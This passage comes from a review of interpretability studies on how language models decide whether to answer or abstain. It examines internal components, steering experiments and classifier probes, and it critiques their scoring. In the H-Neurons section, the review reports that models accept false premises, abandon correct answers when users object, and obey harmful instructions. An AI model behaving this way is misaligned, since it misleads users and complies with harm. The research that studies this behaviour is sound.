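Because each part of a model adds to the residual stream, the margin is approximately a constant plus the contributions of all the attention heads and MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues selected 72 to 87 promising parts in each model and gave each a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to turn every dial off in one run and on in another.

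Most parts that don't matter follow the pressure. If a part stayed on despite the pressure to turn it off, the researchers called it commitment-promoting, meaning that it makes the model more likely to answer. If it stayed off despite the pressure to turn it on, they called it abstention-promoting. Together, the two groups made up 2.0% to 11.8% of a model's parts, with a median of 5.2%.

The parts of the model that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that favoured abstaining. The contributions built up in favour of answering over the first 80% of the layers, whether the model eventually abstained correctly or answered an unanswerable question. The total then fell sharply when the model abstained, but when it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through before falling. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that unsupported answers occur because late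 corrections fail to outweigh the earlier push towards answering.

One of their examples fits this description well. The smallest Llama model was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. KUQ lists this as an open research problem, but the model answered "Yes". One MLP about two-thirds of the way through the model added 8.27 to the margin. The other 19 largest contributions from the selected parts totaled −3.7, including −2.73 from the MLP in the last layer. With the rest of the model included, the margin was 7.94.

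The researchers also trained a small neural network to decide when a model should abstain, using the selected parts' contributions as its input. It made the right decision on 81.4% of questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A network that used the same number of other parts chosen at random reached only 69.4%, so the selected parts contain unusually useful information. On two test sets that weren't used in its training, the first network still beat the sign of the margin by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

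### Is this a failure of control?

Nguyen and colleagues describe unsupported answers as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. On this view, the model already contains the information that a question has no answer but does not use it. If they are right, developers could reduce guessing without teaching models new facts.

The AUROC of 0.811 shows that the residual stream contains some information, on average, about whether questions are answerable, but not that this signal is present for every question. The margins for answerable and unanswerable questions overlap, so some unanswerable questions may be indistinguishable from answerable ones inside the model. Yet the study counted every unanswerable question with a positive margin as a failure to act on the signal, without checking separately that the signal was present in that case.

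The trained network provides better evidence, since it used information that the margin loses when the contributions are added together. But most of its gain came from reducing wrong abstentions, which fell from 32.0% of answerable questions to 12.7%. Since half of the test questions were unanswerable, its accuracy implies that it still answered about 24.5% of those, down from 29.6%, even though it had labelled examples to learn from.

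Part of the gain may also come from a better threshold. The researchers adjusted the network's threshold on separate data but left the margin's at zero. On MuSiQue, the zero threshold made the larger Llama model lean towards abstaining on 74% of answerable questions and towards answering on only 1.6% of unanswerable ones. Its AUROC was 0.875, so lowering the threshold would have corrected many of the wrong abstentions.

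A classifier may also detect a signal that the model cannot use. For example, the question "Who will win the 2050 election?" contains the year, so the residual stream does too, and a classifier trained on labelled examples can learn that such questions have no answer. The model may never have learned to abstain when a prompt contains a future date. The results are consistent with such cues helping somewhat, because the network's accuracy rose most on KUQ, which includes questions about the future. It rose from 70.7% to 92.3% on KUQ and by 7 or 8 points on the other two sets.

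### What changing the parts did

Strengthening the abstaining parts should reduce wrong answers if those parts are simply too weak. Tripling their output made the models more cautious in general but no better at choosing when to abstain. The share of unanswerable questions they wrongly answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but the share of answerable questions on which they wrongly abstained rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the total number of errors barely changed.

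Multiplying the abstaining parts' output by 1,000 had less effect than much weaker amplification, and the rate of wrong answers stayed within about two percentage points of its original level in eight of the ten models. Amplifying the answering parts by the same factor, however, eliminated nearly all the wrong abstentions in most models. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstaining parts can't guarantee an abstention by themselves, however strong their output.

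Another explanation may lie in how the study labels the parts. A part's label depends on which kind of question it contributes more to, not on whether it raises or lowers the margin. In an example from the appendix, a part adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it is labelled abstention-promoting because turning it off helps separate the two kinds of question. Amplifying such a part would produce more answers, so amplifying the whole group could do little to encourage abstention if it contains several of them.

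A part can also count as commitment-promoting when it pushes towards abstention on both kinds of question, for example by subtracting 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. This may explain why removing the commitment-promoting parts changed 31.7% of all decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although removing a push towards answering should have produced more abstentions. The AUROC also fell by an average of 0.17, far more than when random parts were removed. Many of the commitment-promoting parts therefore seem to help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

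The scoring is also debatable in places. In another of the study's examples, the model was given a passage about a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures did not return to parliament, and was asked whose key figures did return. It replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The study counts this as an unsupported answer because it isn't an abstention, but it agrees with the passage and corrects the question's premise. The 20 largest contributions from the selected parts also favoured abstention, totalling −5.22, yet the final margin was about +1.4. The rest of the model must have added about 6.6, which an account based on the selected parts doesn't explain.

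Models contain more information about whether a question is answerable than their decisions reflect. The evidence doesn't establish a failure of control, however, because that information is incomplete and researchers haven't shown that it is in a form the model could act on. The study also excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, so its conclusion doesn't extend to overshadowing or to rare facts that a model has learned poorly.

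### A tendency to comply

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to questions that have correct answers. They trained a simple classifier to predict errors on trivia questions from the activity of neurons, the individual units inside an MLP. In six models, the classifier needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand. It was right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for a classifier that used the same number of random neurons.

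The same classifiers usually worked on questions about things that don't exist, such as an invented medicine, but not for every model. Their accuracy on these questions was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which was lower than with random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the error-linked neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon a correct answer when the user objected, and obey harmful instructions. Lower factors generally had the opposite effect, though some models didn't change steadily. The researchers suggest that invented answers are one result of a broader tendency to give users what they seem to want.

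This result makes it less likely that the neurons merely record that a fact is missing, since obeying a harmful instruction has nothing to do with missing facts. But it doesn't show that compliance causes most invented answers, because the neurons could affect several kinds of behaviour without being the main cause of any.

### Signals for an ambiguous question

None of Nguyen and colleagues' test sets focuses on questions with several right answers, like the one about who played Annie. Models often label such questions as ambiguous when asked but answer them anyway, and the commit-abstain study can't show whether the same internal parts cause this behavior.

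Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, studied ambiguity, mainly in Qwen3-4B. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in one detail, such as "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" and the same question without the year. From 64 pairs, they calculated the average difference in the model's internal state between ambiguous and clear questions. They did the same for questions about fictional and real things, and for harmful and harmless requests.

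Adding the ambiguity direction in some of the middle layers made the model abstain more often on ambiguous questions, and subtracting it made the model abstain less often. The trends were almost identical whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning first. However, adding the direction also made the model abstain more often on clear questions. Each of the three directions also affected the other two kinds of prompt, so Itai and colleagues conclude that the directions share a component.

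That common component may be a general tendency to decline. If so, steering can make a model more cautious about an ambiguous question without helping it identify what is missing. The scoring can't show whether this is the case, because it counts a clarifying question the same as a refusal, as AbstentionBench does.

### Where the signals come from

None of these five studies traced an internal signal to particular training text. The strongest evidence about the signals' origin comes from base models, which have not yet gone through post-training. Ferrando and colleagues found their directions in a base model, and Gao and colleagues report that their neurons still predicted errors in the base versions of the models, so these signals seem to form during pretraining. Post-training may then link them to declining to answer, which would explain why Claude guessed a sport for Michael Batkin in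 plain text but declined in the chat format.

Knowing the stage doesn't show which features of the text matter. Ferrando and colleagues classified names by whether the model could answer questions about them, but didn't count how often each name appeared in the training data. A direct test would use a model whose training text is public and compare how often each name appears with how strongly it activates the known-name direction. Researchers could also train models on invented people, as Zucchet and colleagues did, and vary how often each name appears and how many facts accompany it. If a name that appears often but with few facts activates the known-name direction and leads to invented answers, that would connect the Karpathy error to a specific pattern in the training text.
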